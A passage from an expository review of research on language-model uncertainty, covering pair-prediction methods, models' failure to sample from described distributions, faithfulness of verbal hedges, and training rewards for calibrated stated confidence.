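A different approach is to collect more than one answer per question. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, illustrate the problem with coins. A model may give heads a probability of 50% because it knows that a coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two kinds of coin with opposite biases. Single flips of many coins look the same in both cases, but two flips of each coin don't. Suppose that half the biased coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%:

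| | All coins fair | Half 90% heads, half 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First flip is heads | 50% | 50% |
| Second is heads, if the first was | 50% | 82% |

The first flip of a biased coin helps predict the second because it indicates which kind of coin it probably is, but the first flip of a fair coin doesn't help. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at a classmate's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the subject.

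They train a model on questions that each come with two independent answers, for example from two experts, so that it learns to predict the second answer after seeing the first. To check an answer y later, they compute its probability twice, once normally and once as if an expert had already given y:

variance = p(y) × [p(y again, after y) − p(y)]

For the biased coins, this variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, and its square root, 0.4, is the distance between the model's 50% and the true 90% or 10%. For fair coins, the variance is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that the variance equals the average squared error of the model's probability if the model is calibrated at predicting pairs.

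For questions with many acceptable answers, they use a ratio instead:

confidence = p(y) ÷ p(y again, after y)

The method was tested on a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Asked about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of about 0.8%. That number is hard to interpret alone because a true statement can be phrased in many ways. When the same statement was supplied as a first answer, its probability rose to 3.2%. The confidence is the first probability divided by the second, in this case 25%. "That's an even number" got 53%, close to the even odds expected from a model that hasn't learned the digit. When the model has learned the digit, a first answer adds little information, so the ratio should be close to 100%. In the tests, the share of false statements was usually no higher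 than 100% minus the confidence, as the theory predicts.

The ratio would also handle Wang and colleagues' questions with several right answers. If experts name ten provinces equally often and the model correctly predicts this, each province has a probability of 10% before and after the first answer, so the confidence is 100%. But on a question like the one about KVOS-TV, the ratio doesn't change the confidence once responses are grouped by meaning. Two experts who know the answer always agree, so the second probability is 100% and the confidence stays at 60%.

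The method worked well on images that people find hard to label. Johnson and colleagues trained networks to predict what share of human annotators would choose each label, then compared each network's estimate of its own error with the actual error. In the harder version of the task, they scrambled part of each image and added more classes.

| Method | Expected error | Real error | Expected error, harder version | Real error, harder version |
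|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, using their disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder task, although their real error nearly tripled. The pair method tracked the error closely.

The two answers have to come from whatever the model is trying to predict, such as the experts, because two draws from the model itself reveal only its own answer distribution. The guarantee is still an average over questions that the model can't tell apart. Johnson and colleagues say that their error bounds hold for a question picked at random, not for each fixed question. Pair prediction can show that coins given a 50% prediction are of two very different kinds, but it can't show which kind a particular coin is.

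### Extensions of the pair method

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from two answers to any number k. Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. If every such scan is truly ambiguous, two doctors will disagree on about half of them. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, two doctors will always agree. Pairs of answers show how widely the true probabilities spread around 50%, and more answers per scan show the shape of the spread, such as whether many scans are slightly away from 50% or a few are far from it. Ahdritz and colleagues note that some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so no second answer exists.

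*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies pair prediction to numerical quantities. It likewise concludes that a model trained on one answer per case can learn how uncertain the outcome is overall, but not how much of that uncertainty comes from its own ignorance.

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) work out how many pairs it takes to check and correct a model's estimate of its own error on yes-or-no questions. They add a little random noise to the model's outputs and can then measure the miscalibration with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many. They also prove that no method can do much better in this setting.

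*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one answer per case. It applies to models that report a range of probabilities, such as ensembles. Among all cases with the same reported range, the event must happen at a rate equal to the range's average. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups together different ranges with the same average. But a model could report "either 0% or 100%, equally likely" for a thousand fair coins and still pass, because about half of them would land heads. Flipping each coin a second time would expose the mistake.

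## Whether each run holds the knowledge that many runs show

The psychologists' question about individuals and crowds also applies to language models. If a hundred runs of a model give a well-calibrated 60/30/10 split of answers, each run may have had access to the whole split or only to the answer it gave.

### How runs differ from people

Two runs of a model use exactly the same weights, the numbers that training has set. If both runs get the same prompt, almost the only thing that can differ is the sampler's random picks. In Mozer and colleagues' two-memory model, people disagree because they remember different cakes. Runs can't disagree for that reason, since each can draw on whatever the others can.

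The model also computes the same probabilities for the first token on every run, before the sampler picks anything. Suppose it answers the question about *To Serve and Protect* with a single token. On the run that gave the user KOMO-TV, the model had computed a probability of 60% for KVOS-TV. In this narrow sense each run holds the full distribution, though the sampler outputs only one answer from it.

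Token probabilities are harder to interpret in longer responses. If a response can open with "KVOS" or "The", the first token's probabilities don't show each station's total probability, although the adapter experiment suggests that base models can predict those totals when they answer directly. A reasoning model may produce KOMO-TV as its answer halfway through its reasoning, so the probability of KOMO-TV is close to 100% by the time it writes the final answer. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) therefore switched reasoning off before measuring token probabilities in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*.

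### Iterated learning with GPT-4

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the task that Lewandowsky and colleagues had given to people. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of the same six everyday quantities, at temperature 1. As in the human study, each prediction set the range for the next question. Each step was a separate call, but every call used the same weights, so the chain resembles one in which a single person makes every prediction.

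The chains for life spans settled after about two steps, and the chains for film grosses settled after about eleven, just before they ended. The most common values matched those from the human chains, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye because the human data were available only as figures. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of pharaohs better than people, who overestimate their length.

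A separate task about genes and proteins tested whether the recovered prior could predict new judgments by GPT-4. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments of how strongly a protein turns a gene on, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the flat prior, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. These results weakly support the recovered priors.

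The method assumes that each of GPT-4's answers is a draw from a posterior, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge. This assumption matters most where nobody can check the result, such as the median date of 2042 they obtained for superhuman AI. It also matters for their coin experiment. GPT-4 saw the result of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100, and a program used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. As this was repeated, most chains drifted towards predictions of nearly all heads or nearly all tails. If these results reflect GPT-4's prior, it expects most coins to be extremely biased.

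### How a chain can produce a false prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found another explanation for the coins. Suppose a model scales up what it sees, so it always answers 70 in 100 after seven heads in ten flips. It has no expectations about coins, and its answers aren't random draws. The program then flips a coin ten times, with a 70% chance of heads on each flip. If eight flips land heads, the model answers 80, and the next coin has an 80% chance of heads.

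The number of heads wanders from round to round until all ten flips come out the same. After ten heads the model answers 100, the next ten flips are all heads too, and the chain can never leave. The same happens at zero. On average, the wandering neither raises nor lowers the number of heads, so the chance of ending at each extreme follows from the start:

chance of ending at all heads = heads at the start ÷ 10

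A chain that starts with seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time. The procedure alone produces this result, though it looks like a belief in extremely biased coins. The chains already cluster at the extremes after twelve rounds. If p is the chance of heads, each round lowers the average of p × (1 − p) by a tenth, so for chains that start with a fair coin, the average falls from 0.25 to about 0.07 in twelve rounds. It would be 0.17 if all values of p were equally common.

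Cui and Yu's test is to vary the starting value. If a model answers with draws from a posterior, its chains come to follow the prior wherever they start. If it scales up what it sees, the outcome depends on the start. They tried this with six models at temperature 1:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | At the extremes, in proportions that depended on the start |
| gpt-4o | Nearly always at all heads |
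| Gemma-2-2B | Mostly at all tails |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around 50% heads, whatever the start |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly at low shares of heads, whatever the start |

The results for gpt-4o-mini closely match the formula. gpt-4o's chains end in the same place wherever they start, as if they followed a prior, but Cui and Yu traced this to the model avoiding the answer zero. That removes one of the two traps, so every chain ends in the other. When they repeated the test with life expectancy, all the models gave stable results.

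The test can show that a model doesn't answer with draws, but such a model can also pass. For example, a model could always give the same answer to the same prompt, such as 60 after seven heads and 40 after three. Because its answers lean towards a fair coin, its chains would cluster around 50% from any start. Cui and Yu concede that some fixed rules could pass, though they think that stable results usually indicate a real prior. That seems right here, since the rule contains an expectation about coins. But the spread of the chain comes from the program's coin flips, so it doesn't show how certain the model is.

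With a language model, there is a more direct check, which is to repeat one prompt in separate calls and look at the spread.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, did this with distributions that they stated in the prompt. For example, they asked gpt-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and repeated the request in 200 separate calls. They measured the error as the *total variation distance* between the answers and the target:

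distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |share of draws − target probability|

The distance is the fraction of draws that would have to change to match the target, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no answers in common. Here gpt-4o answered A all 200 times, so the distance was ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Across five such tasks, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, the average distance was 0.52. Seven other prompts did little better, with distances of 0.43 to 0.52. Some of them described the model's bias, included 20 example draws or set out a sampling procedure. When Jang and colleagues instead asked for the distribution, either as a list of 20 example draws or as a set of probabilities, the distance was 0.03. Even a perfect sampler would have an average distance of about 0.04 with 200 draws.

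The description is easy here because the prompt contains the answer. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, each with five possible answers. In one method, gpt-4o answered each question 100 times, each time in the role of a person with a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the national distribution of answers in a single call. The role-played answers missed the real distribution by 0.46, while the single-call estimates missed it by 0.22. For 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, gpt-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats.

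Poor knowledge of public opinion doesn't explain this gap. Even on the 25 questions where the estimates were worst, their error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the role-played answers. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the error of the role-played answers from 0.46 to 0.36. With two open models, the same change brought the pooled answers closer to the distribution each model had described. So the separate runs seem to draw on some of the knowledge in the description, although their answers to a fixed prompt show little of the variety it describes.

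### Where the draws go wrong

The token probabilities already lack the variety missing from the answers. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A odds of about 2.5 million to one over B. Sampling at 70/30 from these odds would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2. Without the request, the odds had been about 650 to one, so asking for a mixture made them more lopsided. Every run computes the first token's full probabilities, but here they don't contain the distribution that the model can describe.

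In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer 1 with a probability of 49% and 0 otherwise. The models answered 0 nearly every time, and when the requested probability was just above 50%, they switched to 1. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum made essentially no difference. In a more realistic task, a piece of genetic code could belong to either of two genes, and the models had to assign it so that the overall totals would be right. Five models correctly reasoned that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but then chose gene B almost every time.

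The same models can correct for this when their context includes their earlier answers. When asked for two answers in one response, each with a 49% chance of being 1, they gave 0 first and then nearly always 1. When asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being 1, most models gave exactly one 1 in most responses. If the answers were independent, about 18% of responses would contain three or more 1s. The models kept to a quota, which gets the proportions about right but makes each answer depend on the others.

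Models also have trouble producing the random number that a draw requires. One of Jang and colleagues' prompts told gpt-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. All 200 of its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. When Gu, De and colleagues supplied the random number, sufficiently large models could turn the description of a distribution into proper draws. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied 0.639 by seven to get about 4.5 and chose the fifth colour.

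Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, used outside randomness differently. They first showed that Llama-3.1-70B could usually tell whether 100 computer-generated coin flips fitted a stated bias, although its own flips usually didn't fit the bias it was asked for. They then had a computer flip a fair coin and asked the model only to accept or reject each result. To produce heads 70% of the time, the model should accept every head and 43% of tails. This method reduced the average error across 101 target probabilities from about 20 percentage points to 6.

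### Differences between models and methods

These failures are widespread. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each, and ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When the models produced all 1,000 numbers in one response, the best passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. With so many draws, a test can detect small errors, but some errors were large. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer in a random position, GPT-OSS-120B put it in position C 55% of the time and position A less than 5% of the time.

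Models vary a lot in how far their answers collapse onto one value. The table shows Jang and colleagues' results for the same five tasks and for a request for a random whole number from 1 to 100. For the last five models, we averaged the distances they reported for each task.

| Model | Average distance from target | Favourite number | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0.52 | 42 | 78% |
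| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 53 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 47 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 1 | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 42 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 73 | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers. So a result for gpt-4o is a poor guide to other models.

Some studies reach more favourable conclusions. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were surprisingly good at generating samples from frequencies given in the prompt. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that the token probabilities of some models, including gpt-4o, roughly followed the requested distribution. Both studies asked for many samples in one response, which explains much of their disagreement with studies that collected samples in separate calls.

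A list can have the right proportions without containing any independent draws. When Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for ten lists of 20 draws, the items came in almost the same order every time. When each list had only one item, the answers fully collapsed onto one option again. Gu, Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which put nearly all their probability on one number at each step. Their finished lists were still about as accurate as other models' lists when the target distribution was nearly even. A good list is therefore evidence that one run can write out a distribution, but not that separate runs will match it.

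### The effect of training

Base models sample better than the assistants built from them. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts for the base models included three worked examples and those for the assistants included none, which could account for part of the difference. But when Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and gradually moved the weights of two base models towards those of their post-trained versions, the error rose with the size of the change. More training on computer code, without instructions, did not make sampling worse.

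Gu, De and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities of the first token. When asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 66% of the probability on one digit, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. Models favour some outcomes over others even before training on a task. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested favoured heads, and that stating the coin's true bias in the prompt only partly corrected this. Larger models did no better.

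Further training can restore much of the ability. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, in which 12 models learned to sample on request, compares two training methods. The first computes the right probability for every next token. Suppose the model should produce 12 with 30% probability, 15 with 20% and 47 with 50%, and each digit is a token. It should then start with 1 half the time, and after a 1 it should write 2 in 60% of cases. The second method trains the model on numbers drawn from the target distribution, so that ordinary log loss rewards it for matching the proportions.

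Both methods reduced the error by a median factor of two to four on types of distribution that the models hadn't trained on. The effect extended to requests that stated no distribution, such as naming a random city or animal. On these requests, the first kind of training raised the number of tokens that shared 90% of Qwen3-14B's first-token probability from an average of 3.5 to 536. This concentration on a few answers is therefore not a fixed property of language models, although the training doesn't make the resulting probabilities accurate about anything.

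### Requested randomness and a model's own uncertainty

When a user asks a model to answer A 70% of the time and B otherwise, the user has chosen the distribution, and neither answer can be wrong by itself. A user who asks where a series debuted wants the right station rather than a spread of answers, and any spread comes from the probabilities that training produced. A model can fail at one of these tasks and do well at the other.

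Base models show this most clearly. In Jang and colleagues' tests, all three base models missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models from the same families were well calibrated when they answered factual questions directly. Training on example answers also seems to affect calibration and the ability to match a target differently. In Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison, one Mistral model was fairly well calibrated after this training. In Jang and colleagues' tests, a Mistral assistant whose developer describes only this kind of training missed its targets by more than twice as much as its base model. These were different versions of the model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

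Failure to sample on request is therefore weak evidence about calibration on facts, and Jang and colleagues explicitly exclude factual recall from their claims. It does show that a single answer, or even 200 identical answers, may not reveal a distribution that the model can describe. Even if gpt-4o answered KVOS-TV in every call, it might still have information favouring KOMO-TV. Researchers in both areas also find that post-training tends to concentrate probability on one answer, which makes a common cause plausible.

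Success at matching a stated distribution on request is equally weak evidence about facts, because the model would still have to find the right split by itself. The iterated-learning studies are closer to the factual case, because their prompts about life spans and cakes don't state a distribution. But the task is to make a prediction, so a model that always gives its best estimate is doing the task as instructed. Its lack of variety isn't a failure, though it prevents researchers from inferring the model's uncertainty from its answers.

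### Which account fits which model

A base model that answers directly is like a person who knows the distribution and reports one draw from it. Each run computes probabilities that, on factual questions, roughly match the chances of being right, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, makes the draw. The knowledge is in the model and the randomness is in the sampler, whereas a person has to supply both.

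Many post-trained models look more like someone who knows the distribution and reports its best summary. Examples are gpt-4o-mini, with its fixed rule for coins, and the models that answer 0 when the chance of 1 is 49%. The comparison also explains how gpt-4o can describe public opinion much better than its separate answers reflect it. The comparison fits less well for models such as GPT-5.4, whose answers still vary, and it doesn't mean that the summary is correct.

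The account in which each individual knows only a few fixed instances can't explain differences between runs, because all runs share the same weights. But something similar may happen within a single run of a reasoning model. Once the reasoning has settled on KOMO-TV, everything that follows builds on that choice, much as the student in the categorisation experiment applied one rule to 128 drawings. The student may have had no other rule in mind, whereas the model's weights still make KVOS-TV available, so a new run that starts from the question alone could reach it.

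## Conveying the spread of answers in one response

The user who got "It debuted on KOMO-TV" could have learned more from a single response. "I think it was KOMO-TV, but I'm not sure" would have indicated that another response might differ, and "Probably KVOS-TV, possibly KOMO-TV" would have included the answer they missed. Models rarely write either unless prompted or trained to.

### Measuring faithful uncertainty

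Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a response faithful if it sounds about as sure as the model's other draws are consistent. They rate each claim in a response on two scales from 0 to 1. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by the response. *Confidence* is the fraction of the model's other draws that don't contradict the claim. The response then gets the score

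faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

The table applies this to the 60/30/10 split, with plausible values for the decisiveness of the hedged responses.

| Response | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It debuted on KOMO-TV" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "I think it was KOMO-TV, but I'm not sure" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "It debuted on KVOS-TV" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
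| "It was probably KVOS-TV" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The answer key plays no part in this. If the series had in fact debuted on KOMO-TV, the flat response would still score 0.3.

A model can also be faithful by being vague. All three stations are in Washington State, so "It debuted on a station in Washington State" contradicts none of the draws, and the model can say it without hedging. Padding also raises the score, because the score averages over claims. "*To Serve and Protect* is a Canadian reality series, and it debuted on KOMO-TV" scores 0.65, though the user learns nothing more about the station. Most tests avoid this problem by using short answers that make one claim.

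To apply the formula, Yona and colleagues drew 20 extra answers to each question and had another model, Gemini Ultra, rate the decisiveness and look for contradictions. Its confidence scores agreed closely with the researchers' own judgments, but its decisiveness ratings may be less reliable. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that scores from the same method had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of hedging phrases, compared with 0.67 for their own version.

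### An average that controls for consistency

A plain average of these scores would favour models whose draws agree. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every question, so its faithfulness equals its confidence. If its draws agree 90% of the time, its average faithfulness is 0.9 even though it expresses no doubt.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results. They call this the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A model that never hedges gets about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, and averages 0.5 across all ten. A perfectly faithful model scores 1. The researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

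That baseline is right for a model that always answers flatly, but too low for one that hedges indiscriminately. If every response has the same decisiveness d, the score works out as

cMFG = ½ + d × (1 − d)

A model that describes every answer as fifty-fifty therefore gets 0.75, although its wording doesn't indicate which answers are less certain. A model that picks its decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 gets about 0.67. A score must be above 0.75 to prove, without other evidence, that the wording follows the model's confidence at all.

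### What prompting achieves

The 2024 study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for a less specific answer where the model was unsure made almost no difference. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped somewhat, and Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70. But decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though their sampled answers disagreed.

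Liu and colleagues extended this to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science as well as trivia. Without a special prompt, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, and the exact wording of the prompt mattered little. More elaborate strategies, such as worked examples or step-by-step instructions, added as much as 0.08 to the scores.

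The MetaFaith method has a language model write a system prompt that describes the model under test as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Without the description of self-awareness, the same prompts produced scores of about 0.69 and 0.67, so encouraging hedges accounted for much of the gain. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from a simple request for hedging 83% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed.

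None of these scores is above 0.75, so indiscriminate hedging could have produced them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), a later study, gives some reason to think it contributed. The study allowed for models using hedges consistently but not as people do. For example, a model might write "perhaps" only when nearly all its draws agree. This would mislead a new reader but inform one who had learned how the model uses the word.

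To look for such a code, they computed the average confidence behind each hedging phrase for 13 models on 11 datasets. Within a dataset, the phrases' averages typically varied by 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean is 80%, GPT-5's phrases differ by about 13 percentage points, so a reader who knew the code would still learn little from the choice of phrase. The code also changed from task to task. Using GPT-5's average for a phrase on one dataset to predict the confidence of other answers gave an error of 11 points on that dataset and 26 points on a different one.

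Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order on different datasets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So the presence of a hedge can carry some information even when its exact wording adds very little.

Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a metacognitive prompt like MetaFaith's. The phrases became harder to tell apart in all four, and for Llama-3.1-8B the variation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. People may well prefer such responses to flat ones, but the hedges in them are a poor guide to how often the model would answer differently.

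### Fine-tuning on a model's own draws

Training works better than prompting, at least for short answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built their training examples from what the model itself had said:

1. Draw ten responses to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. Compute the confidence of each response from the other nine.
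3. Add a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the hedged responses.

This training doesn't require knowing the right answers. Because the examples include the rare answers as well as the common one, the model should learn to hedge each answer without changing how often it gives that answer. The researchers found that the answer distribution changed little. For OLMo2 13B, one of the models they trained, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three question sets.

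The same model's faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Indiscriminate hedging can't explain this score, because it is above 0.75 and the model used hedges from the whole range. Assigning the same mixture of hedges at random would have scored about 0.63. The gains also appeared on two other question sets, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77, though all three sets consist of short factual questions. Hedging stayed faithful when the model sampled its responses instead of always taking the most likely token, which matters because a reader may be seeing an unusual response.

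After training, the method adds only a few words to each response. But the responses can be strange. A 30% confidence maps to "unlikely", so our user would read something like "It is unlikely that it debuted on KOMO-TV." On PopQA, where the model's sampled answers often disagree, the model labeled about a third of its own answers "impossible". Our user's response also doesn't mention KVOS-TV, so the user learns only that KOMO-TV is a weak answer.

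### Summarising the whole distribution

A response that names the alternatives needs a different kind of score. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ideal summary of the answer distribution, one that lets a reader predict the model's next answer as well as someone who has seen many sampled answers.

Their score, SelfReflect, measures this with a fill-in-the-blank test. For each question, the researchers draw 50 answers as the reference and another 50 as test items. They hide one word of a test answer and have a separate judge model predict it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 reference answers. The score is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, averaged over words, answers and 1,000 questions per dataset. A lower score is better. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the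 summary is perfect if the two sets of predictions are identical for every hidden word.

Suppose the test answer is "It debuted on KVOS-TV" and the test hides the station. After reading the reference answers, an ideal judge gives the three stations 60%, 30% and 10%. After reading "It debuted on KOMO-TV", it gives KOMO-TV 100%. If all pairs of words count as equally far apart, the distance is the total variation distance used earlier for requested randomness:

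½ × (|0.6 − 0| + |0.3 − 1| + |0.1 − 0|) = 0.7

An unhedged answer of "KVOS-TV" has a distance of 0.4, and a summary that gives all three stations with the right percentages has a distance of 0. Real scores are far smaller and closer together because most hidden words are easy to predict either way, and because the method deliberately blurs the judge's probabilities so that synonyms count.

The score detects small differences between summaries. In 94% of cases, it ranked a good summary above one that was accurate but left out some possibilities, whereas a language model asked to rate the summaries directly did so in 48%. The score also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

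Kirchhof and colleagues then compared several ways of getting a summary from 16 models. The table gives scores in thousandths for five of them, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Model | Plain answer | Asked to list possibilities | Reasons, then summarises | Summarises 10 draws | Summarises 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
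| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Average time, all models (seconds) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Asking a model to reflect rarely produced a better summary of its distribution than the plain answer, and for the larger models the result was usually worse. Many questions have only one answer in the distribution, and for these the plain answer is the best possible summary. Llama 3.3, for example, gave the same answer every time on 63% of questions. Prompts for reflection tended to add doubt that the draws didn't show. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about the possibilities first, its summary offered several answers on 36% of questions even though its draws all gave one. The plain answer has the opposite fault, giving only one answer on the 46% of questions where the draws gave several.

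Reasoning models did no better. QwQ 32B scored 96 for a plain answer, 105 when it reasoned and then listed possibilities, and 90 when it summarised 20 draws.

Drawing answers and then summarising them helped nearly every model, and ten draws did almost as well as 20. The average improvement was about five points, which may be close to the limit. On one subset of questions, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's draws scored 90, against 88 for the model's own summaries. A model can therefore describe its answer distribution when it is given the draws, but it can't predict them from a single run. The earlier result that gpt-4o could describe public opinion better than it could sample it doesn't carry over, because it concerned a distribution in the world rather than the model's own answers.

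A judge model also found the right answer more often in summaries based on draws (76%) than in plain responses (71%). Length accounts for some of this difference, since a response that names several answers has more chances to include the right one. SelfReflect doesn't penalise length, and Kirchhof and colleagues point out that pasting all 50 draws into the response would probably get an excellent score.

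### Rewarding honest confidence

Several groups train models to state a probability with the answer and reward them according to whether the answer is right. This differs from the rewards described earlier, which act on how often the draws agree. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their method, RLCR, gives the reward

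reward = r − (q − r)²

The first term pays for being right and the second is the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so for any given answer the model does best by reporting the answer's real chance of being right. That report scores p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the running example, "KVOS-TV, 60%" scores 0.36 on average and "KOMO-TV, 30%" scores 0.09. "KVOS-TV, 100%", which overstates the chance, scores only 0.20.

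Both terms are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest "KVOS-TV, 60%" would lose 0.24 on average. The type of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest answer would score 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, on average, and the model would again do better by deliberately giving the absurd answer, which would score zero.

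Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering these questions requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant ones to make the evidence incomplete. The table compares RLCR with training with an ordinary reward for correctness. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The unfamiliar tasks are six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

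| Training | Tokens per HotpotQA response | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 92 | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 249 | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| RLCR, no written analysis of uncertainty | 113 | 61.7% | 9 points | 56.5% | 26 points |

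On familiar questions, the stated confidence is close to well calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it is still off by 21 points on average, which is much better than the untrained model's 40 but too inaccurate to read as a probability. Most of the benefit comes from the reward, since it largely remains when the model skips the written analysis. A developer can therefore keep the analysis and get responses more than twice as long, or drop it and accept somewhat worse calibration.

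A model's confidence scores can also be inconsistent across repeated draws. Only one answer to each question can be right, so its confidence in rival answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. If a model answers "KVOS-TV" with 70% confidence in one draw and "KOMO-TV" with 60% in another, the total is 130%, though each response looks reasonable alone. RLCR's totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often went above it on unfamiliar tasks, though less so than with the ordinary reward.

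### Training on the entropy of the draws

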